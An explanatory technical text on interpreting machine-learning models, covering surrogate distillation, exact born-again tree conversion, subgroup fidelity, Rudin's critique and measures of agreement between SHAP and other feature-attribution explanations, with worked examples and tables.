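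The table shows how well a neural network and three surrogates distilled from it predicted the real outcomes in five data sets. For the first two data sets, the measure is the typical size of the error, so lower is better. For the other three, it is the percentage chance that the model ranks a positive case above a negative one, so higher is better.

| Data set | Network | Additive surrogate | Additive with pairs | Decision tree |
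|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hire | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loans | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.66 |
| Telescope signals | 94.06 | 90.75 | 90.75 | 91.44 |
| Pneumonia | 82.18 | 82.24 | 82.23 | 79.38 |
| Credit (FICO) | 79.37 | 79.42 | 79.44 | 78.19 |

Interactions clearly matter in the bicycle hire data, where adding terms for pairs of features cut the error from 0.98 to 0.60. In the pneumonia and credit data, the plain additive surrogate predicted as well as the network, and the tree did worse than both.

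Tan and colleagues also tested whether people could use the surrogates. They recruited 50 people who were doctoral students in technical subjects or had taken a machine-learning course, and showed each of them one surrogate of the bicycle-hire network. Of those who saw five additive curves, 45 per cent ranked all five features correctly, compared with none of those who saw a tree of depth four. A third of those who saw the curves found an error in the data, compared with 8 per cent of those who saw the tree. But everyone who saw a tree with only two features could work out how a change in temperature would alter the prediction, compared with 14 per cent of those who saw two additive curves. The groups had about 6 to 12 people each, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the best form of surrogate depends on the reader's task.

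Correlated features make the curves harder to interpret. In another test, Tan and colleagues doubled the number of bicycles hired whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18 degrees, then retrained the network and its surrogate. A bump appeared in the curve for temperature, as it should, but also in the curve for "feeling" temperature, whose correlation with temperature is 0.988. The curves alone don't show whether the network divided the effect between the two features or the surrogate did so when it copied the network.

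### Born-again trees

All these methods approximate the teacher, but a tree ensemble can be converted exactly into a single tree. Breiman and Shang (1996) coined the name "born-again tree" for a tree trained on data that an ensemble had labelled. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, kept the name but looked for the smallest tree that gives the same answer as the forest for every possible input.

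This is possible because a forest has finitely many thresholds. Suppose three trees vote on a loan, with amounts in thousands. The first votes to refuse if income is below 30, the second if debt is above 10, and the third if income is below 50. Extending these thresholds across the whole range of inputs divides it into a grid of six cells, and the vote is the same everywhere within a cell.

| | Debt up to 10 | Debt above 10 |
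|---|---|---|
| Income below 30 | Refuse (2 of 3 votes) | Refuse (3 of 3) |
| Income from 30 to below 50 | Accept (1 of 3) | Refuse (2 of 3) |
| Income of 50 or more | Accept (0 of 3) | Accept (1 of 3) |

The method then looks for the shallowest tree that reproduces the grid. It uses dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem, stores the answers and combines them. The parts here are regions, meaning rectangular blocks of cells. A region in which every cell has the same answer needs no split, so its depth is 0. For any other region R,

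depth(R) = the minimum, over all possible splits, of 1 + max(depth(left part), depth(right part))

In the example, the right-hand column needs one split, at an income of 50, and the left-hand column needs one at 30. Splitting on debt first therefore gives a depth of 1 + 1 = 2. Splitting on income first, at either threshold, leaves one part that still needs two levels, so the depth is 3. The best tree splits on debt first and has four leaves, while the three original trees have six in total.

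This example has only 18 regions, but ten features with three thresholds each produce about a million cells and ten billion regions. The algorithm avoids most of them by using the fact that a region never needs a deeper tree than a larger region that contains it. If the left part of a split already needs at least as much depth as the right, moving the threshold further right cannot make the tree shallower, because it only enlarges the left part. The algorithm can therefore skip all those thresholds.

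Even so, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof uses 3-SAT, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false can satisfy k conditions, each offering three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Vidal and colleagues build one small tree for each condition, which outputs "true" when the condition holds, and add k − 1 trees that always output "false". With 2k − 1 trees, "true" wins the vote only if all k conditions hold. If no assignment satisfies them all, the forest always outputs "false", and the smallest equivalent tree is a single "false" leaf. A fast way to find the smallest tree would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. The same argument shows that even checking whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is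 NP-hard.

They tested the method on six data sets, using forests of ten trees with a maximum depth of three. The table gives the average number of leaves over ten training samples for three of the data sets and for all six together.

| Data set | Forest, all trees | Exact tree of least depth | The same, pruned | Exact tree with fewest leaves | The same, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 | 890.1 | 23.1 |
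| COMPAS | 46.7 | 119.9 | 31.2 | 37.1 | 11.4 |
| Pulsars | 42.6 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 6.4 |
| Average of all six | 51.2 | 567.0 | 32.8 | 227.1 | 16.3 |

For the pulsar data, the exact tree is small enough to read. For the breast cancer data, it is far larger than the forest it replaces, because a single tree has to represent every combination of votes separately. Many of its leaves describe cases that do not exist, such as a pregnant man. Pruning removes any split with no training cases on one side, which reduces the average number of leaves from 567 to 33.

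The pruned tree still matches the forest on every training case, but it is no longer guaranteed to match on new ones. Average accuracy on new cases hardly changed (80.4 per cent before pruning and 80.3 after), but in the breast-cancer data it fell from 95.3 to 94.6 per cent, so the two models must have disagreed on some cases. Similar accuracy is weaker evidence that two models agree than matching predictions are, because the models can make the same number of mistakes on different people. Like f and g, the pruned tree and the forest may also divide the credit between features differently. The exact tree has the same SHAP values as the forest's vote, because it is the same function.

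Finding the tree with the least depth took about 7 seconds on average, and finding the one with the fewest leaves took about 4 minutes. The time rises exponentially with the number of features. A faster version doesn't guarantee the smallest tree but still matches the original model exactly. It picks splits from a sample of 1,000 cells, and when all the sampled cells have the same answer, it uses an optimisation program to prove that the rest of the region does too. Its trees were about a fifth larger on average but took 0.28 seconds to build.

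Later methods keep the exact match but don't reduce the ensemble to a single tree. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm by Emine and colleagues (2025) that drops trees from an ensemble and reweights the rest. It searches for an input on which the smaller ensemble gives a different answer, adds that input as a constraint, and repeats until no such input remains. Two methods from 2026 guarantee a match only for plausible inputs, so they do less work to match implausible cases like the pregnant man. The result is still an ensemble, so it may be smaller without being readable.

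### Approximate surrogates for random forests

Forests often have hundreds of trees, so most analysts have to use an approximation. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways to produce an approximation, along with an ordinary decision tree trained on the real outcomes. They used 11 simulations, in which they knew the true pattern, and 67 public data sets. Each forest had 500 trees. To keep the surrogates small, they generally required every leaf to contain at least 10 per cent of the training cases, which allows at most ten leaves.

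They measured how closely each surrogate matched the forest's predictions and, separately, how closely it matched the forest's use of variables. The method that scored best on one measure often didn't score best on the other.

| Method | How it works | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM | Fits a tree to the forest's outputs, with a linear formula in each leaf | Closest predictions on 23 of 28 data sets with numerical outcomes; their software did not support classification |
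| inTrees | Takes rules from the forest's own branches and puts the best in an ordered list | Best average rank for matching predictions on 39 classification data sets |
| Most representative tree | Picks the tree in the forest that is most similar to the others | Closest match in the use of variables, but poor at matching numerical predictions; up to 671 splits |
| Artificial representative tree | Builds a new tree with a structure close to the forest's | The most compact, with two to five splits in the simulations |
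| Node harvest | Averages over overlapping groups of cases | Did well in simulations, but gave results for only 13 of the 28 numerical data sets |

For numerical outcomes, a plain linear model was among the three closest on half of the data sets. The paper recommends the linear model whenever it does about as well as SLIM, because one formula is easier to explain than several.

The main results are ranks, so they show which surrogate came closest but not whether it came close enough to rely on. Mairhöfer and colleagues also used default or recommended settings throughout, and tuning could change the order. An analyst can use the ranking to choose two or three candidates but still has to measure their fidelity on the problem being studied.

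Fidelity needs a baseline because two models trained on the same data will agree on many cases simply by learning the same pattern. In a simulation of digit recognition with 17 irrelevant variables, the ordinary decision tree matched the forest's predictions most closely, even though it had never used the forest's outputs. To measure how much the distillation contributed, an analyst can train the same kind of model on the real outcomes and compare its agreement with the black box to the surrogate's.

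The simulations also show that explaining the model can conflict with explaining the data. In one simulation with 92 irrelevant variables, the most representative tree used all 92, which Mairhöfer and colleagues consider a flaw. The tree is misleading about the data, but it comes from the forest itself, so the forest does split on those variables. A surrogate that leaves them out understates the forest's use of irrelevant variables.

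### Fidelity within subgroups

A surrogate that matches a black box's decisions in 95 per cent of 10,000 test cases differs from it in 500, and these mismatches could be spread evenly or concentrated in one group.

| Group | Cases | Mismatches | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subgroup | 400 | 300 | 25% |
| Everyone else | 9,600 | 200 | 97.9% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

The surrogate does worse than chance on the subgroup, where it is wrong 75 per cent of the time. A size limit can easily cause this. If every leaf must contain at least 10 per cent of the cases, a tree fitted to 10,000 cases cannot give a group of 400 its own leaf, even if the black box applies a completely different rule to that group.

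Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured gaps in fidelity between protected groups in data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the American justice system. Using two types of black box and four explanation methods, they found that fidelity differed significantly between groups. Training the surrogates to do well on the groups with the lowest fidelity narrowed the gaps in some settings but not all, so they recommend telling users about any gap that remains.

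*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) trained a neural network to predict Californian house prices, using only districts in the middle 80 per cent of incomes, and distilled it into a linear surrogate. The surrogate's fidelity to the network, measured as R², was about 0.65 for that middle group but 0.289 for the poorest tenth. Because the network's training data excluded the poorest districts, this is a test of unfamiliar cases as well as of a subgroup. The gap would probably be smaller if the data had included them.

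R² can be misleading within subgroups because it also depends on how much the black box's scores vary there. Suppose the average squared gap between the surrogate and the black box is 0.02 in both the full population and a subgroup. If the variance of the scores is 0.20 in the population and 0.04 in the subgroup, R² falls from 0.90 to 0.50, although the surrogate is just as close to the black box. Reporting the average squared gap alongside R² helps readers tell whether the surrogate is worse in a subgroup or the scores there just vary less.

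Fidelity estimates for small groups are also noisy. With 40 test cases and a true fidelity of 95 per cent, the standard error is over three percentage points, so among dozens of small groups a few will show low fidelity by chance. If the black box accepts new queries, the analyst can use it to label more cases from a suspicious group and measure again. If the gap is real, the analyst can fit a separate surrogate for that group.

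### Whether the surrogate is stable

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still change its structure when refitted to a new sample. Trees are especially prone to this. If a first split on income removes 10.2 per cent of the error and one on debt removes 10.0 per cent, another sample may reverse their ranking. The new tree then starts with debt, and all its later splits may change too, even though its predictions are almost the same.

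When the black box stays fixed, all this variation comes from the sample and the fitting of the surrogate. It therefore differs from the instability in the previous section, where the analyst retrains the model. Confusing the two can make a stable black box look unstable. Variation in the surrogate is also easier to reduce, because real outcomes are limited and noisy, while a black box that answers queries can label as many inputs as the analyst submits and normally gives the same input the same score each time. If the surrogate's structure still changes with very large samples, several surrogates must match the black box about equally well, and the analyst should not present any one of them as the black box's logic.

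The first split is a poor measure of stability, since trees with different first splits can be equivalent. A better one is the Rand index, which Mairhöfer and colleagues report from an earlier comparison of four tree methods. It is the share of all pairs of cases that two trees treat alike, meaning that both trees put the pair in the same leaf or both separate it. Ten cases make 45 pairs, so if two trees treat 36 of them alike, the index is 0.8. Analysts can also compare the surrogates' SHAP values. Mairhöfer and colleagues leave the stability of explanations to future work, so their ranking does not show which of the 12 methods would give similar explanations after a refit.

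Even an exact conversion to a single tree passes on any instability in the forest. In the credit data used by Vidal and colleagues, the shallowest tree that exactly reproduced the forest had 5 leaves for one training sample and 269 for another, although the samples overlapped heavily.

### What a faithful surrogate can miss

High fidelity shows that a surrogate is close to the black box on average. It doesn't show that the surrogate has captured what makes the black box better than a simple model. Eshbaugh demonstrates this with the linearity score, which measures how much of a network's output a linear formula can reproduce:

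λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here f is the network and g is the linear formula closest to it. The linearity score is the R² measure of fidelity for this best linear surrogate. On an artificial curve, y = x sin(x) with a little noise, the network predicted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 against the true values. Its linearity score was −0.01, which clearly shows that a linear surrogate would be useless here.

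The linearity score for the medical insurance cost data was 0.92, which most analysts would consider a good match, so it would not alert them to a problem. The table compares how well each model predicted the actual costs.

| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

The network outperforms a linear model by 0.09, and the surrogate loses all of that advantage. This loss is almost inevitable, because a linear surrogate has to leave out the nonlinear part of the network and cannot predict costs better than the best linear model on the cases used for fitting. Fidelity remains high because the nonlinear part is a small share of the network's output, even though it is the reason for using a network.

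The surrogate's other shortfall, from 0.78 to 0.67, is harder to explain. If both linear models were least-squares fits to the same cases, they could differ only if the network's errors contained a linear trend. A gap of 0.11 would mean that this trend made up most of the network's total error of 0.13, but a well-trained network would normally have learned such a simple pattern. Differences between the training and test cases may therefore explain part of the gap, and it would be unwise to expect one this large elsewhere.

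The house-price experiment shows that fidelity can also stay the same while the surrogate's relative accuracy changes. In the middle income group, the surrogate's typical error was 0.72 and the network's was 0.52. In the richest tenth, which the network had not trained on, the surrogate's error was 0.84 and the network's was 0.93. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups. It measures how far apart the two models' predictions are, so it can't be used to tell which model is more accurate.

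A useful report therefore gives the surrogate's fidelity and the accuracy of three models: the black box, the surrogate, and a model of the same type as the surrogate but trained directly on the outcomes. If the directly trained model is as accurate as the black box, the black box may be unnecessary.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin centred her argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) on that last possibility. She argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong for some cases, because one that was right for every case would be the same function as the black box, and people could use it instead. A surrogate with 90 per cent fidelity is wrong about one decision in ten, and the people affected cannot tell whether theirs is among them. Even when its outputs match the black box's, the surrogate may use different features. She also disputes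 the assumption that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features such as income or prior offences.

The evidence on exact conversion largely fits her first point. The exact born-again tree can replace the forest completely when it is small, as it is for pulsars, but if it has hundreds of leaves, the analyst has to prune it to make it readable, which turns it back into an approximation.

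Her claim about accuracy holds for only some of the data sets used by Tan and colleagues. In the pneumonia and credit data, a readable additive model matched the network's accuracy. On an artificial, purely additive function, the network had an error of 0.14, compared with 0.02 for an additive model trained directly on the data. In the bicycle-hire data, however, the best readable surrogate had an error of 0.60 and the network 0.38. A readable model trained directly on the outcomes might have come closer to the network's accuracy, but we can't assume that such a model always exists. Vidal and Ferry prefer readable models wherever possible, but accept that more complex ones often predict better and then need explaining afterwards.

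Another reply, which does not depend on accuracy, is that Rudin's advice is for people who choose which model to use, and an auditor usually cannot choose. A regulator, journalist or court examining a proprietary score such as COMPAS can collect its outputs but cannot replace it. Building a better model would not explain how the existing one has treated people. Without a surrogate, an auditor often has no explanation. The surrogate's errors are still just as serious, so the auditor needs to measure its fidelity for every group they draw a conclusion about.

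The owner may also have reasons to mislead the auditor. Tan and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who built biased models whose explanations looked innocuous. These models detected the artificial inputs that common explanation methods generate and behaved differently on them. An auditor can make such deception harder by distilling from scores that the black box gave to real people in ordinary use, before its owner knew about the audit.

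## Making explanations comparable and measuring their agreement

Fidelity shows whether two models give similar outputs. Comparing their explanations takes more care, because explanations can differ for reasons unrelated to the models. Even a single model can get conflicting explanations under different settings, so the settings have to match for any measure of agreement to be very informative.

### What must match

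Each example here explains one model, or an exact copy of it, in two ways, so all the disagreement is false.

The two explanations should be computed on the same cases. Suppose a linear model adds 20 points of risk for low income, which half of all applicants have, and 30 points for a past bankruptcy, which 2 per cent have. Each applicant's SHAP value for income is +10 or −10. The SHAP value for bankruptcy is +29.4 for applicants who have one and −0.6 for everyone else. The average absolute SHAP value over all applicants is 10 for income and about 1.2 for bankruptcy. If the analyst averages only over refused applicants, and 40 per cent of them have a past bankruptcy, the figure for bankruptcy rises to about 12, while the figure for income stays at 10.

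Comparable explanations must also explain the same output. Many classifiers add up contributions as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert the total to a probability p. For example, an applicant with log-odds of −3 has a risk of 4.7 per cent. A missed payment would add 2 to the log-odds and raise the risk to 27 per cent, while a guarantor would instead subtract 3 and lower it to 0.2 per cent. The guarantor has the larger effect in log-odds (3 against 2) but the smaller effect in probability (4.5 points against 22). Default settings can easily cause this mismatch, because TreeSHAP, a fast method for calculating SHAP values in tree models, normally explains the log-odds of a boosted model but the probability of a random forest.

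SHAP fills in unknown features from a set of background cases, and changing those cases can reverse the sign of a feature's contribution. If each extra thousand of income lowers the risk by half a point, an income of 40,000 lowers it by 5 points against a background average of 30,000 and raises it by 5 points against an average of 50,000. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, therefore used the same background cases and random samples for every model, so that two models with identical outputs everywhere would get identical explanations. The choice of background still affected how much disagreement they found. In credit-card data, pairs of models that differed only in the random seed had different top-three features or signs 51.1 per cent of the time with a background of 100 real cases, and 72.1 per cent of the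 time with a single average applicant.

Explanations can also appear to contradict each other because they explain different classes. When there are only two outcomes, the explanation for "will default" is the explanation for "will repay" with every sign reversed. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, avoided this by explaining the favourable outcome for everyone. The models' decisions should match too, as described earlier, but requiring this can remove many cases. Thackshanaramana required all five models to agree and kept 68.3 per cent of the test cases on average. The removed cases probably include many borderline ones, so analysts who apply this filter should report how many cases it removes.

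The explanations must also use the same features. One-hot encoding turns a category such as housing, with three possible values, into three yes-or-no columns, while some tree programs accept it as one feature. If the three columns get 4, 3 and 3 points for an applicant and income gets 6, income ranks first, but adding the columns' points gives housing 10 and puts it first. The analyst should add the signed points for each case before taking absolute values. Encoding also changes what share of the features the top five represent. The German Credit data had 20 features in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), but 70 after Ley and colleagues encoded them.

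When features are correlated, the explanations being compared need to use the same rule for filling in unknown values. The marginal and conditional rules divide the credit differently even for a single model, as they did for f = x₁.

Normalisation can apply to the inputs or to the attributions. Some methods use the gradient, the change in output per unit of a feature. Measuring income in pounds instead of thousands makes its gradient a thousand times smaller, so income drops down the ranking. Ley and colleagues put all inputs on a common scale partly for this reason. SHAP values don't depend on the units of the inputs, but they do depend on the units of the output. If one copy of a model reports risk in percentage points and another as a fraction, SHAP values of 12 and 8 in the first become 0.12 and 0.08 in the second. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values gives 0.6 and 0.4 in both.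 Dividing by the plain sum is unsafe, because contributions of +6 and −5 would become 600 and −500 per cent. Dividing by either sum hides a real difference when one model's predictions are more extreme than the other's.

### Measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as disagreement between two explanations. Of these, 24 said that raw values from different methods are not directly comparable. They looked instead at whether the top features were the same (21 people), whether the features pushed the prediction in the same direction (19), and whether they came in the same order (18). The usual measures of agreement make these same comparisons.

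| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks | Sizes, and also signs if the ranking uses absolute values |
| Top-k overlap | Features in both top-k lists, divided by k | Order, signs, and everything below the top k |
| Sign agreement | Features in both top-k lists with the same sign, divided by k | Order, sizes, and everything below the top k |
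| Signed-set agreement | 1 if both top-k lists have the same features with the same signs, otherwise 0 | Order, and how close the lists came to matching |
| Consistent direction of contribution | 1 if no feature in either top-k list has opposite signs in the two explanations, otherwise 0 | Whether the lists have any features in common |

The formula for ρ assumes that no two features tie. If some do, for example because many features have a value of zero, the analyst gives tied features their average rank and calculates the Pearson correlation between the ranks.

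An example from Brunet and colleagues shows how much the measures can differ. One explanation gives four features the values 0.4, 0.7, −0.9 and −0.1, and the other gives them −0.5, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.3.

| Features compared | Overlap | Sign agreement | Signed-set agreement | Consistent direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 1, the lists contain different features, but neither feature changes sign. With k = 3, the lists contain the same features, but the first feature raises the prediction in one explanation and lowers it in the other. The rank correlation of the absolute values is 0.8 and does not reflect this reversal. An analyst who tried several values of k and reported only one could therefore get almost any result. It is best to choose k in advance, for instance by setting it to the number of reasons a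 refused applicant will receive.

Overlap also needs a baseline, because two random lists of k features out of n share a fraction k/n of their features on average. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features in the COMPAS data, where random lists would score 0.71 on average and no pair of lists could score below 0.6. With 90 features, random lists of five would score about 0.06. An overlap of 0.7 is therefore no better than chance with seven features, but strong evidence of agreement with 90.

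Ley and colleagues applied three of the measures to neural networks that differed only in their starting weights. The table gives average scores for SHAP values, where 1 means full agreement.

| Data set | Columns | Sign agreement, top 5 | Signed-set agreement, top 5 | Consistent direction, all columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 6 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
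| Home equity loans | 23 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| German Credit | 70 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Credit-card default | 90 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

For credit-card default, one could truthfully report that the networks agree on 82 per cent of the top features and their signs, that they give 29 per cent of people the same top five features with the same signs, or that they almost never agree on the direction of every feature. The last score is low largely because it includes features with almost no effect, whose values can easily change sign. When Ley and colleagues limited that measure to the top five features, the score was usually 1, meaning full agreement.

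### A worked example

Thackshanaramana lists the weights that XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, and logistic regression give to the features of one defendant in the COMPAS data. Both models predict a high risk of reoffending. Each model's list names five features, and the two lists cover six in total, so the table gives each model a weight of zero for the feature its list omits.

| Feature | XGBoost weight | Rank | Logistic regression weight | Rank | Squared rank difference |
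|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 0.38 | 1 | 0.29 | 2 | 1 |
| Age | 0.24 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| Charge degree | 0.18 | 3 | 0.08 | 4 | 1 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.11 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Sex | 0.09 | 5 | 0.16 | 3 | 4 |
| Race | 0 | 6 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 12, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (6 × 35) = 1 − 72/210 = 0.66

The top-three lists share prior convictions and age, so their overlap is 2/3. (The freight study described earlier divides by the number of distinct features across both lists, which gives 2/4 here.) The overlap is 0 for k = 1, because the top features differ, and 4/5 for k = 5. The weights in each list are all positive and sum to 1, which suggests that they are shares of the total with the signs removed. If so, none of the sign measures can be calculated from them.

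The paper reports ρ = 0.30 for this pair, but the listed weights give 0.66, or 0.60 using only the four features that appear in both lists. The original calculation may have included features that the paper does not list. The discrepancy matters because the paper counts a pair as substantially disagreeing when ρ is below 0.5, so this pair counts as disagreeing at the reported value but not at either recalculated one.

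The calculation also shows a weakness of ρ. The change the defendant would notice, the swap between prior convictions and age, accounts for only 2 of the 12 points of squared difference, while juvenile felonies and sex account for 8. If only the top two features had swapped, ρ would have been 0.94. The top feature is therefore worth reporting separately, to show whether a person would be given a different main reason.

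### From single cases to a whole model

SHAP explains one prediction at a time. To rank features for the whole model, common software averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over all cases. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten practitioners, all of whom used such rankings somewhere in their work. The paper compares the average with three other summaries: the full range of a feature's SHAP values, the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, and the share of cases in which the feature is among the top three.

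In a model that predicts whether people in American census data earn at least $50,000 a year, capital gains had the third-highest average effect (0.73) but were among the top three features for only 20 per cent of people. Their average was high because they had a very large effect on the predictions for a few people. Hours worked per week had a much lower average effect (0.43) but were among the top three features for 34 per cent. Capital losses ranked eighth by average effect and second by the full range of effects, again because of a few extreme cases.

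Seven of the practitioners then studied a model, first with the usual ranking and later with all four. They became less sure that they understood it. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, because the single ranking had made the model look simpler than it was. One practitioner used the rankings' disagreement about capital gains to find outliers in the data. Several worried about the extra time. The sample is too small to show how common either reaction would be.

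Averages can also hide a complete conflict between two models. Suppose one model gives income 10 points and debt 0 for the first applicant, and income 0 and debt 10 for the second, while another model does the reverse. Both features average 5 points in both models, so the global rankings are identical even though the models disagree about both applicants.

It is safer to measure agreement for each case before summarising. Brunet and colleagues averaged agreement over all pairs of models for each of 1,000 applicants and plotted the results, which shows whether disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated among a few people. The analyst should also check subgroups, as with fidelity. The number of pairs can exaggerate the amount of evidence, because only 100 models are needed to make 4,950 pairs.

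### Noise in the explainer

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the model's expected output for every subset of features, and 30 features have about a billion subsets. Most methods therefore use a random sample of subsets, so two runs on the same model and the same case can give different answers. To measure this noise, the analyst reruns the explainer with a new random seed and calculates the agreement between runs, using the same measure as for comparing models. If reruns on one model agree at only ρ = 0.8, a correlation of 0.75 between two models is hardly evidence that the models differ.

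Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, which took 3,000 samples for the German Credit data. For COMPAS they needed no approximation, because seven features have only 128 subsets.

Thackshanaramana ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input and found a variance of 0.000, compared with 0.145 between models. (The paper also describes the second figure as 21.6 times the first, which is impossible if the first is zero.) TreeSHAP uses no random sampling, so this result was predictable. The main comparison used KernelSHAP to explain the logistic regression, and KernelSHAP does sample, so the repeated-run control has to cover it as well. Computing the logistic regression's SHAP values with the formula for linear models would avoid the noise altogether, but that formula gives values in log-odds, so the trees would have to be explained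 in log-odds too.

### Different methods on one model

Even without noise, two methods can explain the same model differently. Krishna and colleagues, who call this the disagreement problem, applied six methods to the same models: KernelSHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one case) and four methods based on gradients. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, so features that one method ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom of the other's ranking.

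Some disagreement between explanation methods arises because they measure different things. Take the model 2x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. The gradients are 2 and 1, which measure each feature's effect per unit and rank x₁ first. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives 2 and 5, the amounts the features add to this output, and ranks x₂ first. Krishna and colleagues found consistently strong disagreement between these two methods and consistently strong agreement between methods that measure similar things.

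Agreement also depends on the level of detail. For photographs divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between two gradient methods that scored individual pixels was 0.001.

Practitioners have no settled way to resolve such conflicts. In a follow-up survey, 14 people said they had encountered them at work. Seven chose a method by a personal rule of thumb, such as ease of use or a favourite algorithm, and five described no way of deciding. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was closer to the model.

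Comparing models with the same explanation method requires one that works on all of them. Gradient methods suit neural networks but not trees, whose outputs change in steps. Once the analyst has a suitable method, they can repeat the comparison with a second. Thackshanaramana did this to check the paper's main claim that two tree models agree more closely than a tree model and a linear one. The gap in average ρ was 0.261 with SHAP and 0.078 with LIME, which was run on five of the data sets. Tree models still agreed more closely with LIME, but the gap was smaller, perhaps because LIME approximates every model with a linear one and so makes different models look more alike.

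*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree about it. The developer can then set the amount of disagreement. But agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are correct when the model was trained to produce it.

### Whether explanations can tell models apart

Suppose a program ignores the model and always prints "income, debt, age", with the same values and signs. It would score perfectly on every measure above for any pair of models but reveal nothing about any of them. A less obvious version ranks features by their correlation with the real outcomes. Its output would look sensible and might help someone studying the data, but it would still be the same for every model.

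High agreement is therefore informative only if the method would have given different explanations for models that work differently. DFKI, the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, notes in its catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations that there may be distinct but valid reasons for different models' predictions, so neither high nor low agreement always reflects the quality of an explanation. A simple control is to train one more model without the feature that usually ranks first. That model cannot use the feature directly, so the feature's marginal SHAP value must be zero. If a method still ranks the feature first, the agreement among its explanations of the other models is not evidence about how they work.

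Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that an explanation should depend on the model, a principle they call model relativism. They criticise a common way of scoring explanations of linear models, which compares them with the model's coefficients using overlap, sign agreement and rank correlation. Suppose one model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and another has 0.5 and 0.3. The first feature counts 2.3 times as much as the second in one model and 1.7 times as much in the other, but any explanation gets the same score for both because the order and signs of the coefficients are the same. A method can therefore score well by giving both models the same explanation. An analyst who cares about the difference has to compare normalised sizes as well as ranks.

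AXE is a proposed score that tests whether the features an explanation names can predict the model's outputs. For each case, AXE takes the explanation's top n features, finds the real cases most similar on those features alone, and predicts the model's output from its outputs for those cases. The score is the share of outputs predicted correctly. AXE doesn't compare the explanation with an ideal answer or use artificial inputs.

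To test AXE, Rawal and colleagues recreated the attack by Slack and colleagues, using models that based their decisions on race or sex but made a harmless feature appear responsible. In all ten combinations of model and data set, AXE scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. In one COMPAS test, it gave 0.97 to the explanation that named race and 0.76 to the one that named the harmless feature. Two existing scores, which alter features and measure how much the output changes, failed in three and seven of the ten tests. The tests were fairly easy for AXE because a single protected feature determined the decisions and each explanation named just one feature.

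AXE would not distinguish f = x₁ from g = x₂ when the two features are always equal in the data. Either feature predicts the outputs of both models perfectly, so an explanation of f that names x₂ would get a perfect score. Rawal and colleagues accept this result because they think models that behave the same on real cases should have similar explanations. An auditor who needs to know which feature a model's formula contains still has to test the model on artificial cases, where an attack like Slack's could mislead them.

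## Why equally accurate models give different explanations

Two models that give the same output for every possible input, such as a forest and a single tree that copies it exactly, get the same SHAP values with the same background cases. So if the settings match and the explainer adds little noise, different explanations mean that the models are different functions. The analyst can then ask where the functions differ and why training produced both.

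### Where the functions differ

Two models can make the same decisions from different scores. Suppose a bank refuses applicants whose risk of default is above 50 per cent. Half of all applicants have low income, half have high debt, and the two are independent. Model A starts at a risk of 10 per cent and adds 35 points for low income and 10 for high debt. Model B also starts at 10 per cent but adds 10 points for low income and 35 for high debt.

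| Applicant | Risk under A | Risk under B | Decision by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | 10% | Accept |
| Low income only | 45% | 20% | Accept |
| High debt only | 20% | 45% | Accept |
| Both problems | 55% | 55% | Refuse |

Both models give the refused applicants the same decision and the same score. But A's SHAP values for them are 17.5 points for income and 5 for debt, and B's are the reverse. This is because SHAP compares their score with other applicants' scores, which differ between the models. If the analyst explains the decision instead, coding a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0, both models have the same SHAP values, because their decisions match in all four groups.

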